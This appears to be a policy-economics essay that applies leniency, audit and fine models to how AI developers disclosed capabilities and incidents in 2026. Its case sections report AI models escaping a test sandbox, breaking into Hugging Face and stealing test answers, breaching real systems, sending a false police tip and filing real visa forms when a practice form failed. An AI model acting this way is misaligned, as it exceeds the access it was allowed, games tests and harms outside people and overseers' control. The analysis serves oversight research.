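Competition authorities offer a more generous deal to members of cartels, which are groups of competing firms that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. The US Justice Department has had a leniency programme since 1978, but few firms used it until the department rewrote the terms in August 1993. The first firm to confess now receives automatic immunity for itself and its cooperating staff, and no other member of the cartel can get it. A firm can get immunity even after an investigation has begun, if the department has not already learned of the cartel from someone else.

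Joe Harrington's *Leniency Programs* counts 17 applications before the reform, about one a year, and one or two a month afterwards. In 2001 the department's head of criminal antitrust enforcement said that over the previous five years the programme had uncovered more violations than all the department's search warrants, secret recordings and informants combined.

A small example shows why only the first firm gets immunity. Suppose two firms run a cartel, and each would pay a fine of 300 if convicted. If both stay silent, the cartel is worth 20 to each, after allowing for the risk that the authorities discover it without a confession. If only one confesses, the cartel ends, that firm pays nothing and the other pays 300. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first, so each expects to pay 150.

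A firm that fully trusts its partner stays silent. If it thinks its partner will confess with probability y, silence is worth 20 × (1 − y) − 300y and confessing is worth −150y, so confessing is better once y is above 20/170, or about 12%. Each firm also knows that its partner is making the same calculation. If the second firm to confess also got immunity, either firm could safely wait for the other to confess first.

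*The Impact of the Corporate Leniency Program on Cartel Formation* finds in a theoretical model that full leniency always makes collusion harder, but that partial leniency can make it easier than no leniency at all. One reason is that a reduced fine makes a failed cartel less costly for its members. In laboratory experiments, leniency generally reduces the number of cartels, though in some experiments the cartels that still form charge higher prices.

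#### Counting cartels that nobody has found

The rise in applications does not show that the reform reduced the number of cartels. Suppose 100 cartels exist, the authorities uncover 10% of them each year, and 10 new ones form each year. If leniency raises the discovery rate to 20% and nothing else changes, discoveries jump from 10 to 20 a year. The number of cartels then shrinks, and discoveries gradually return to 10 a year. If leniency also cuts the number of new cartels to 5 a year, discoveries still jump to 20 but eventually fall to 5.

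An initial jump in cartel discoveries after a leniency reform suggests better detection, and a later fall below the starting level suggests deterrence. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, built a model of cartel behaviour to draw these inferences and applied it to all US cartel cases brought over 20 years. The results were consistent with improvements in both detection and deterrence after the 1993 reform.

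Some of the deterrence may have come from heavier penalties rather than the leniency programme, because new federal sentencing guidelines had introduced formulas for cartel fines in 1991. Other evidence on leniency is also mixed. Brenner (2009) found no sign that the European Commission's first leniency programme, from 1996, made collusion harder. Among more than 500 cartels that the Justice Department prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, the stronger amnesty policy had no significant effect on when cartels broke up, although it had some association with fewer of them forming. An authority busy with confessions may also spend less time looking for unreported cartels.

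#### Who could race a single AI developer?

A developer that hides a bad test result has no partner who might report it first. If nobody else knows about the result, y is zero, and offering immunity to the first party that comes forward gives the developer no reason to hurry. The offer creates urgency only if somebody else knows about the hidden result and is free to report it.

ACC Docket's *To Report or Not to Report?*, which advises company lawyers, says that employees often pose the greatest risk that the authorities will learn of a violation. Under the US False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government, a whistleblower can receive up to 30% of the money recovered. At that rate, a whistleblower could receive up to $90 million from a $300 million sanction for concealment.

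Publicity also encourages employees to come forward. In *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Leonelli (2025) used a rule under which the US workplace safety regulator issued press releases for only some violations. After a press release, whistleblower tips at nearby facilities in the same industry rose by about 15%. The increase was larger when the release mentioned the whistleblowing programme and in counties with stronger protections for employees. The extra tips led to more inspections, more detected violations and fewer injuries.

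A 15% rise would help modestly against a single developer. In the earlier example of 20 employees who each had a 1% chance of speaking up, it would raise the chance that at least one did from 18% to about 21%. Most employees also lack a cartel member's strongest reason to hurry, because they face no large fine if somebody else speaks first. A reward available only to the first informant would give them a reason to hurry.

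Outside auditors could give developers a firmer deadline for self-reporting. If an auditor had to tell the regulator about an understatement within 30 days of finding it, the developer would have at most 30 days to report it first and qualify for leniency. Auditors may currently have little freedom to make such reports. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors usually work under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. They recommend standard contract terms and a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry jobs.

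Rival laboratories know less. A rival can test a released model and might notice that it is more capable than its developer reported, but it can't see what the developer knew, and it may exaggerate to harm a competitor. Rivals would be more useful sources if they were part of the concealment, for example if several developers agreed to keep their testing budgets low so that none of their models crossed a threshold. Those developers would be much like a cartel, and immunity for the first to confess could work as it does in antitrust.

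### Why firms comply when the expected fine is small

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington pointed out that most firms appeared to comply with American environmental regulations in the late 1970s and early 1980s, even though inspections were rare, violators were seldom punished and fines were small. If firms reported or complied only when the expected penalty made it worthwhile, such weak enforcement should have led to widespread violations. Economists call this apparent contradiction the Harrington paradox.

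#### Harrington's two groups

Harrington's own explanation was that regulators target their inspections. His model, which Stafford later extended to include self-reporting, divides firms into a trusted group with few inspections and a target group with many. A firm caught violating moves into the target group, and a firm there can return to the trusted group if an inspection finds it in compliance.

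Suppose compliance costs 10 a year and the law caps the fine at 20. The regulator inspects 10% of trusted firms and 40% of targeted firms each year, and any targeted firm that passes an inspection becomes trusted again. A targeted firm that always violates expects to pay 0.4 × 20 = 8 a year in fines, less than the cost of compliance, so it would never comply if it looked only one year ahead.

A firm that looks further ahead can do better by complying while it is in the target group and violating while it is trusted. It will spend about four fifths of its time in the trusted group, at an expected cost of 2 a year, and one fifth in the target group, at a cost of 10. Its average cost is 3.6 a year instead of 8. A fine too small to deter a violation by itself therefore produces some compliance, because passing an inspection also returns the firm to lighter scrutiny. This effect is called enforcement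 leverage.

The regulator inspects an average of 16% of firms a year. If it spread those inspections evenly, violating would cost 3.2 a year and no firm would comply. With the same number of inspections, targeting gets a fifth of firms to comply, which is still far from the near-universal compliance the paradox describes.

Leverage could be useful for AI where the law caps the penalty for concealment. A regulator could audit every release from a developer it had caught understating a capability, until the developer passed several audits in a row. The threat would be a stronger deterrent for a developer that releases a model every few months than for one that does so every two years.

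#### Reputation, beliefs and doubtful facts

Firms may comply for reasons other than targeting, such as protecting their reputation with customers, investors or neighbours, whose reaction could cost them more than a fine. Some managers may also want to think of themselves as law-abiding. Livernois and McKenna's model offers another explanation, in which low fines encourage firms to admit their violations.

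Managers may also overestimate the risk of inspection. In the example, a trusted firm would comply if it believed its chance of being inspected was above 50%, although the true figure is 10%. Such beliefs could deter violations with few inspections, but a developer that had seen several of its reports pass without an audit would probably lower its estimate.

The paradox may also be smaller than it seems. In 2001 Norway's pollution agency found no serious violations but found minor ones at about 80% of firms. Only serious violations carried harsh penalties, so this pattern is much as Becker's theory would predict. Recorded compliance can also be high because few inspectors are looking for violations. For AI, a long run of capability reports without a proven falsehood could mean that developers are honest or that audits are too weak to detect false reports.

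### What records of disclosures leave out

A regulator that receives 90 self-reports can't tell from that number whether firms committed 100 violations and reported most of them, or committed 900 and reported a tenth. If reports rise to 120 the following year, firms may have become more honest, searched harder for violations or broken the rules more often. The first two would count in favour of the programme and the third might count against it.

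The studies deal with undetected violations in different ways. Miller's model uses the timing of cartel discoveries, so its conclusions depend on its assumptions about how cartels form and end. Toffel and Short compare similar facilities, but a facility in the comparison group appears more compliant than it is if it has an undisclosed violation.

Guerrero and Innes compare total toxic pollution, rather than disclosures, in the same industries across American states with different self-audit laws between 1989 and 2003. Government inspections fell along with pollution under limited protections, and both rose under sweeping immunity. For AI capability reports, there is no equivalent of total pollution that outsiders could measure.

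Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest an experiment in which the EPA would announce, in selected areas, that disclosure would not affect a firm's chance of inspection. If firms there then disclosed fewer minor violations, this would suggest that they had been disclosing them to distract the agency.

A regulator could also estimate how often firms conceal capabilities by auditing a random sample of those that report nothing. Suppose it audits 50 such reports and finds 4 false ones. If audits expose 80% of false reports, the sample probably contains about 5, or 10%. If they expose only 30%, it probably contains about 13, or 27%. The regulator would therefore need to know what share of false reports its audits expose, which it could measure by giving its auditors models whose capabilities it had already established.

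## What AI developers disclosed in 2026, and what followed

AI developers' capability and incident reports from 2026 allow a rough comparison of their conduct with the economic models. Nobody set out to measure r, p or d, but the cases give some idea of how much developers lost by being honest, how likely outsiders were to check, and how much a check could reveal.

### A "High" rating and a complaint

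In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. The group said the framework required special safeguards at that level against behaviour such as a model deceiving its developer or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have added them. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

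OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said that its tests and in-house experts had found no such autonomy in the model, but that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxy tests. The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

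The complaint is an example of a reporting charge (r) because it rested on OpenAI's own rating of the model. If OpenAI had rated it below High, the Midas Project would have had much less basis for a complaint.

The dispute also shows how a developer can report a capability honestly and still avoid the burden. Suppose ambiguous wording gives a developer a 70% chance of escaping a burden of 100, whether it reports the capability or an auditor exposes it. The expected burden of reporting honestly is then 30, and the chance of discovery needed to induce honesty falls from 25% to 30/330, or about 9%. The ambiguity lowers the expected burden of honesty only because the public usually goes without the safeguards.

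### METR's audits of Anthropic

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times in 2026. These reviews resemble the audits in the models, except that Anthropic agreed to them in advance. A developer that expected a bad result could have declined, so the frequency of these reviews is weak evidence about p for the industry as a whole.

Anthropic's February report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, based partly on an internal survey about the model's use. METR (2026) published a review of the report in May. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the report's conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence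 alone. An auditor that checked only whether the conclusion was right would have missed the problems with the survey.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto or redact their review. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models' abilities were limited. But they considered the report far from adequate to rule out misalignment confidently, and examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

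Anthropic let METR publish this criticism without redactions, which counts in the company's favour. A veto over publication still weakens an audit as a deterrent, because a developer can use it when an audit goes badly enough, and the public won't notice that a review is missing if it didn't know one was under way.

#### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR had much better access for its November work on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that from 12 August to 29 October METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and interviewed researchers. METR did not request or receive access to the models themselves. An audit like this can uncover a hidden test result but is less likely to uncover a capability that the developer's own tests missed.

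Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for research acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises its two conditions: the company must observe or expect capabilities to improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research, and the speed-up must plausibly be due to AI.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

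METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low in mid-July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brinsa reports that METR also suggested it would have been more informative to describe the factor as about 2 than as below 2. The public statement was defensible because the central estimate was below 2, but it left out a doubt that mattered a great deal to anyone asking whether the company had crossed its threshold.

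METR could not have proved the statement false. Its main analysis used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about benchmark difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

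The choice of baseline adds to the uncertainty. METR compared recent progress with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained earlier pace. If that pace was 10% above METR's baseline, a doubling by METR's measure would be only about a 1.8-fold increase (2/1.1) under the policy. So even with good access, an auditor may be able to show that a report omitted important doubts but not that its verdict was wrong.

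#### What readers could not check

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers' work. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

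Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a competitor could copy a method that doubles the pace of research. Publishing the method might also increase the danger that the threshold is meant to manage. But the redactions also removed the evidence a sceptic would need to challenge either the company or METR.

Redactions can also weaken deterrence when the main penalty for an understatement is lost trust. Suppose a concealer loses 300 in reputation when exposed by an audit that readers can check, but readers give a heavily redacted audit only half as much weight. The sanction then falls to 150, and the chance of discovery needed for honest reporting rises from 25% to 100/250, or 40%. A regulator that could read the full audit and impose its own penalty would avoid this problem.

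Some audits need fewer redactions. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the information redacted from its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was not important to the report's conclusions. The report was a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A joint study also avoids singling out one company, which should lower r for every participant.

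#### Reporting a threshold to investors

METR published its assessment on 5 November, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, quotes a securities filing from that week in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. She thought it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

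The timing suggests that the audit may have prompted a more candid report, but Anthropic had other reasons to be candid. A company that misleads investors in a share offering can face lawsuits, and its lawyers would have known that METR had just published contrary evidence. Investors may also have welcomed the news, because faster research could mean better products. As in the example where customers and the regulator read the same report, a developer that benefits from telling one audience the truth has less to lose by being honest with the other. Anthropic's filing is therefore weak evidence of how a developer would report a capability that investors don't want, such as skill at making biological weapons.

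### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had been testing the models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in software that connected the environment to the outside, reached the internet and stole the test's answers from Hugging Face.

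OpenAI says its own security team noticed the unusual activity, but by the time the two companies made contact, Hugging Face had already stopped the attack and begun reconstructing it. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI later said it went public the day after it started working with Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena, writing later in July, listed the time between the breach and its detection among the facts outsiders still lacked.

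Once the victim had gone public, silence was risky for OpenAI, because investigators might have traced the agents to the company anyway. The case is therefore evidence of what one developer did when a technically skilled victim was already investigating, and weaker evidence of what developers do when no one is investigating.

An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not hear about it until September, Information Age reported in November. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI may have been slow to detect the breach rather than reluctant to report it, and the two problems would call for different remedies.

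#### What the disclosure cost

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI tightened its controls, which slowed its research. It shut down and encrypted the unreleased model involved, and brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to help with the review. The breach itself made most of these measures necessary, and OpenAI would have needed them even if it had fixed the problem in secret. In the economic models, they resemble the burden K more than the reporting charge r.

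The reporting charge consisted largely of demands for more information. Late in July Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original statement and promised more later. Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives were putting significant pressure on OpenAI to give its side of the story. On 30 September a U.S. Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents. In his testimony for the hearing, Chris Painter (2026) discussed the case and similar problems across the industry.

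OpenAI also benefited from its candour. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive praises OpenAI for its help with the investigation. OpenAI sells models with advanced hacking skills, and it used the occasion to argue that defenders need access to them.

#### Whether the law required a report

Arnold and Llerena doubt that any state law required OpenAI to report the breach. They examine laws in California, New York and Illinois, which define a "critical safety incident" in identical terms, although only California's was in force in July. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and don't apply here. The fourth concerns a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. It has several conditions, and an incident must meet all of them:

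- **Deception.** The models got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. They may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and the public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide this.
- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** OpenAI was deliberately testing hacking skills, but on a specific task in a closed environment. It had apparently not designed the test to provoke deception or an attack on a real company, so the incident arguably meets this condition.
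- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest condition to satisfy. The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, and was a long way from the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage that the laws are concerned with.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states more categorically that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the law's wording better, because the exclusion depends on what the evaluation was designed to elicit. On either reading, OpenAI could make a strong case that it had no duty to report.

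If so, OpenAI faced no legal penalty for staying silent, so the threat of one can't explain why it came forward. A legal duty might not have added much anyway, since the existing laws require little more than the date and a short summary, and OpenAI voluntarily published more than that. Arnold and Llerena also point out that a report is supposed to produce information about whether an incident involved deception or greater risk, but a developer often can't tell until it has investigated.

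### Who found the other incidents

Outsiders and developers discovered several more incidents during the year. The table draws on Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and on Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). All the models in the table are Anthropic's.

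| What the model did | Who found it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests (three incidents) | Anthropic, by searching its records | Disclosed on 30 July |
| Broke into a real system in the same way (a fourth incident) | Anthropic, after gathering records for METR | Happened in January, found in August |
| Took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations | AISI, while testing the model | Disclosed on 4 August |
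| Sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police | Anthropic | Sent in July, detected in late September, police told in early October |
| Filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website | Anthropic | Filed in May and August, disclosed in October |

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought its models could have reached the internet. The search missed some transcripts, which the company noticed only while preparing material for METR. An audit can therefore be useful before the auditor examines anything, because it gives the developer a reason to check its own records.

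Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access, and the company used its own model, Claude, to review those. Anthropic found no other incidents of similar or greater severity. Searching further was the opposite of strategic ignorance, since each extra search could only have given the company more to disclose. The result depends on how well the scan and Claude's review worked, and an outsider could test both by planting known incidents in a sample of transcripts.

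AISI reported unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%, which gives readers a rate that a company's list of incidents doesn't. The rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. But readers can compare it with results from later tests under the same conditions, whereas a list of incidents can grow because a company runs more tests or searches harder.

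#### OpenAI's running list

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for tracking, investigating and disclosing unexpected behaviour by its models. It included reports on six cases from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases, according to Fortune. Most dated from May or June, so they took three months or more to reach the public.

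Under a voluntary scheme, the developer decides what is worth reporting. OpenAI had not separately disclosed the case known as the wiki incident before an outside report exposed it. The company said that it had considered the case similar to examples of misalignment it had already shared, and that its disclosure practices needed to expand. The explanation may well be sincere, but a developer with a bad incident to hide could say the same thing, and outsiders could test the claim only if they learned about the incident some other way.

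### Visa forms and a demand for immediate disclosure

The visa applications did little direct harm but had a large political effect. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

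The White House's new AI task force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. According to Hoefer, over the next week or so the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process, and three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance that covers near misses as well as incidents, including incidents that affect nobody outside the company.

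Anthropic's honesty therefore helped bring new demands on the whole industry. Suppose these demands cost each developer 20. Anthropic then pays a reporting charge of 20, which it could have avoided by staying silent, but its competitors also pay 20, so it suffers no competitive disadvantage. If the government had investigated only Anthropic, the company would have lost money and been put at a disadvantage. A regulator that wants more disclosures has some reason to respond with rules for everyone instead of extra scrutiny for the company that came forward.

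A rule requiring immediate disclosure must also specify when the deadline starts to run. Police in Philadelphia criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the false tip, but most of that time passed before Anthropic knew what the model had done. A deadline that ran from discovery would have shortened the delay by a couple of weeks at most. It would also put the most pressure on developers that monitor their models closely, because those that don't look for incidents won't discover any to report. To shorten the time before discovery, a rule would have to require monitoring as well as disclosure.

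Candid incident reports create legal risks too. Hoefer notes that a good report may show what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. That information could help other developers prevent a similar failure, but it could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor build a case. A more useful report may therefore have a higher r, unless the law protects the company that writes it.

### Why companies came forward

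Fear of exposure explains some of the disclosures better than others. It fits the Hugging Face case, in which the victim had already published, and perhaps Anthropic's fourth cybersecurity incident, which METR might have found in the transcripts. It fits the original search of 141,000 transcripts less well, because Anthropic did not know what it would find. The company may still have worried that the owners of the affected systems would trace the activity, especially after OpenAI's announcement nine days earlier.

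Companies may also want to influence the rules. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to include stronger security requirements. Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such protections might be necessary but could create a "moat" around established firms, because smaller ones would find it harder to pay for the staff and technology. OpenAI had argued in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs that early-stage teams often couldn't.

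Reputation is another possible motive, particularly for companies that present themselves as careful, and so is sincere concern. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, citing AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI. His call is consistent with the company's later report that it had met its acceleration threshold, but it is also consistent with an attempt to shape public opinion before the share offering.

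Developers with these different motives can make the same disclosure today but behave differently later. A developer that fears exposure will probably disclose less if audits become rare. One that wants to shape a law has less to gain from disclosing once the law has passed. One that is sincerely concerned could keep disclosing even if enforcement is weak, but a regulator can't assume that every developer is sincere, or that its concern will last through a change of management or a shortage of money.

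### The companies that stayed silent

Arnold and Llerena warn that, while reporting remains mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will attract more scrutiny than those that don't. The events of 2026 are broadly consistent with this. The Midas Project based its complaint on OpenAI's own rating, and OpenAI's statement about Hugging Face led to demands for more details. If a reader ranked developers by the number of incidents they had published, OpenAI would be near the bottom, partly because it publishes a list.

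It is harder to say whether silent companies did better overall. OpenAI disclosed both the breach and Astra's Critical rating and still released the model in September, and Anthropic went ahead with its plans to sell shares. Neither case shows what would have happened if the company had stayed silent. Scrutiny might have driven away customers or staff from both companies without stopping a launch, or their openness might have attracted some.

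In July, KQED found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and cautioned that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others might have had some too. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered a real company's systems during testing, according to CNN, and Google confirmed similar cases in September, according to The Indian Express. Their earlier silence was therefore not a sign of safety, whether or not the companies knew about the incidents in July.

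As in other industries, the record omits anything that companies hid successfully. Suppose five developers each had four serious incidents, and two disclosed all of theirs while three disclosed none. The public would see eight incidents at two companies and none at the other three, just as it would if those three had been safe. The problem is worse for capability reports. Hugging Face noticed that somebody had broken into its systems, but nobody outside a company would notice that it had tested a model too lightly to find a dangerous ability.

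## Current audit, penalty and leniency rules measured against the models

When an AI model misbehaves, its developer still largely decides what to report, when and how, as Fischer and Presta point out in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). Several laws narrow that choice, and two more take effect in January 2027. The table compares these laws with the accord that leading AI companies reached with President Trump in September 2026.

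| Rule | What developers report | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | safety framework, risk assessments for new models, critical incidents within 15 days | state officials review incident reports; no required audit |
| New York's RAISE Act (January 2027) | safety framework, critical incidents within 72 hours | a state office; no required audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 (January 2027) | similar to California and New York | an independent auditor every year from 2028 |
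| EU AI Act and its code of practice (in force) | safety framework, a risk report for each model, serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | the EU's AI Office, which can demand documents and test models |
| White House accord (nonbinding) | no binding duty; officials are designing an incident process | auditors that the companies hire by 31 December 2026 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. When those with annual revenue above $500 million release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

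SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so skipping a test it committed to in that framework is a violation. The law does not specify which tests a developer must run, and the developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

European law covers testing in more detail. The AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how. Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

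### Fines set against the burden

Suppose that crossing a capability threshold costs a developer $40 million in safeguards, delay and lost sales (K = 40), and that an honest report brings no further charge. A developer caught concealing bears the same $40 million cost and also pays the fine, S. Under the condition adapted from Kaplow and Shavell, a developer does better to report honestly if the chance of discovery, p × d, is at least 40/(40 + S).

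| Rule | Maximum fine ($ million) | Calculation | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, or a first violation in New York | 1 | 40 / 41 | 98% |
| A later violation in New York | 3 | 40 / 43 | 93% |
| EU AI Act, for a company with a turnover of $50 billion | 1,500 | 40 / 1,540 | 2.6% |
| White House accord | none | 40 / 40 | 100% |

The EU figure is so low because the AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider up to that amount for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models or for giving false or incomplete information in response to a request for documents.

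Amendments to California's SB 53 cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. At $10 million, the required chance of discovery would have been 40/50, or 80%. An auditor whose checks exposed 80% of understatements could have reached that by checking every report. At $1 million, even checking every report would not be enough.

A $1 million fine suits duties that cost little to obey. Suppose a developer has already fixed the cause of an incident, and reporting it would cost $100,000 in staff and lawyers' time. A 10% chance of discovery would then be enough to make reporting worthwhile. The fine could therefore work fairly well for routine incident reports but badly for a finding that would delay a launch.

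California's SB 53 also limits its penalty clause to large developers. A company that trains a frontier model and has less than $500 million in revenue must report critical incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

#### What the maximum fine leaves out

The calculations assume that every concealer who is caught pays the maximum penalty, which is unlikely. SB 53 ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, and the Commission must consider how serious an infringement was and how long it lasted. If the Commission imposed 10% of the maximum on average, the required chance of discovery would rise from 2.6% to 40/190, or 21%. At 1%, it would be 73%.

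The burden could also be much larger than $40 million. A company with a turnover of $50 billion takes in about $960 million a week. If a new model would have brought in a tenth of that, a one-week delay would cost about $96 million in revenue, although customers might buy later. A burden of $96 million would raise the EU figure to 6% and the Californian figure to 99%.

Repeated violations, by contrast, lower the required chance, because California's cap applies to each violation separately. An understated capability might appear in the report on a new model and in four quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and the developer might also have broken its own framework. If a court counted six violations, the maximum penalty would be $6 million and the required chance would be 87%. The court would have to count 120 violations to bring the required chance down to 25%.

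An order to withdraw a model could matter more than any of these fines. The AI Act lets the Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a withdrawal cost a developer $200 million on top of a $1 million fine, the required chance of discovery would be only 17%. But a court or regulator would have to act while the model was still earning money.

Investors, victims and customers can add to the cost of exposure. SB 53 leaves other legal duties and remedies in place, so a developer that misleads investors can still face a securities lawsuit. In the example, these other losses would have to total about $119 million to lower the required chance in California to 25%. The fine would then be less than 1% of the total sanction. These losses are less predictable than a fine. Victims usually can't sue until they have been harmed, and a private company has fewer investors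 who could sue than a public one.

Finally, a regulator must prove the violation. SB 53's ban on false statements exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption protects honest developers from penalties for borderline judgements, but it also lowers d for understatements that rest on weak elicitation, because a developer can defend weak elicitation as ordinary practice.

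### Audits, auditors and insiders

The rules with the smallest fines need the most reliable audits, but most of them don't require any. Illinois is an exception, as the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Requiring audits by law also provides a commitment to carry them out.

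An annual audit could still be too slow or too shallow. A developer that releases a model in January and faces an audit in December has almost a year to profit from an understatement. If the auditor checks only whether the company followed its own procedures, the auditor may miss a capability that those procedures failed to bring out. To deter understatement, the audit would have to expose 98% of cases if the sanction were $1 million, as in California, but only 25% if exposure led to total losses of $120 million.

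The European fine requires fewer audits. Suppose developers release 20 frontier models a year in Europe. If audits never miss an understatement and the full fine is certain, one audit every two years is enough to deter understatement. If audits expose only 30% of understatements, the AI Office needs one or two a year. Many regulators could manage that, but the AI Act does not set a number. It lets the AI Office evaluate a model in certain circumstances, so the Office has to commit to regular audits itself if it wants developers to expect them even when nothing has prompted one.

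#### The accord's auditors

*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories. The four-point accord focuses on independent audits and internal controls. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that on 3 December the administration and the companies set deadlines for the accord's main goals, including hiring external auditors by the end of the month. Reuters reported that minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January.

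The accord therefore raises p without setting any S. Whether it deters concealment depends on what companies lose when an auditor reports a problem, and on how often the auditor finds and reports one.

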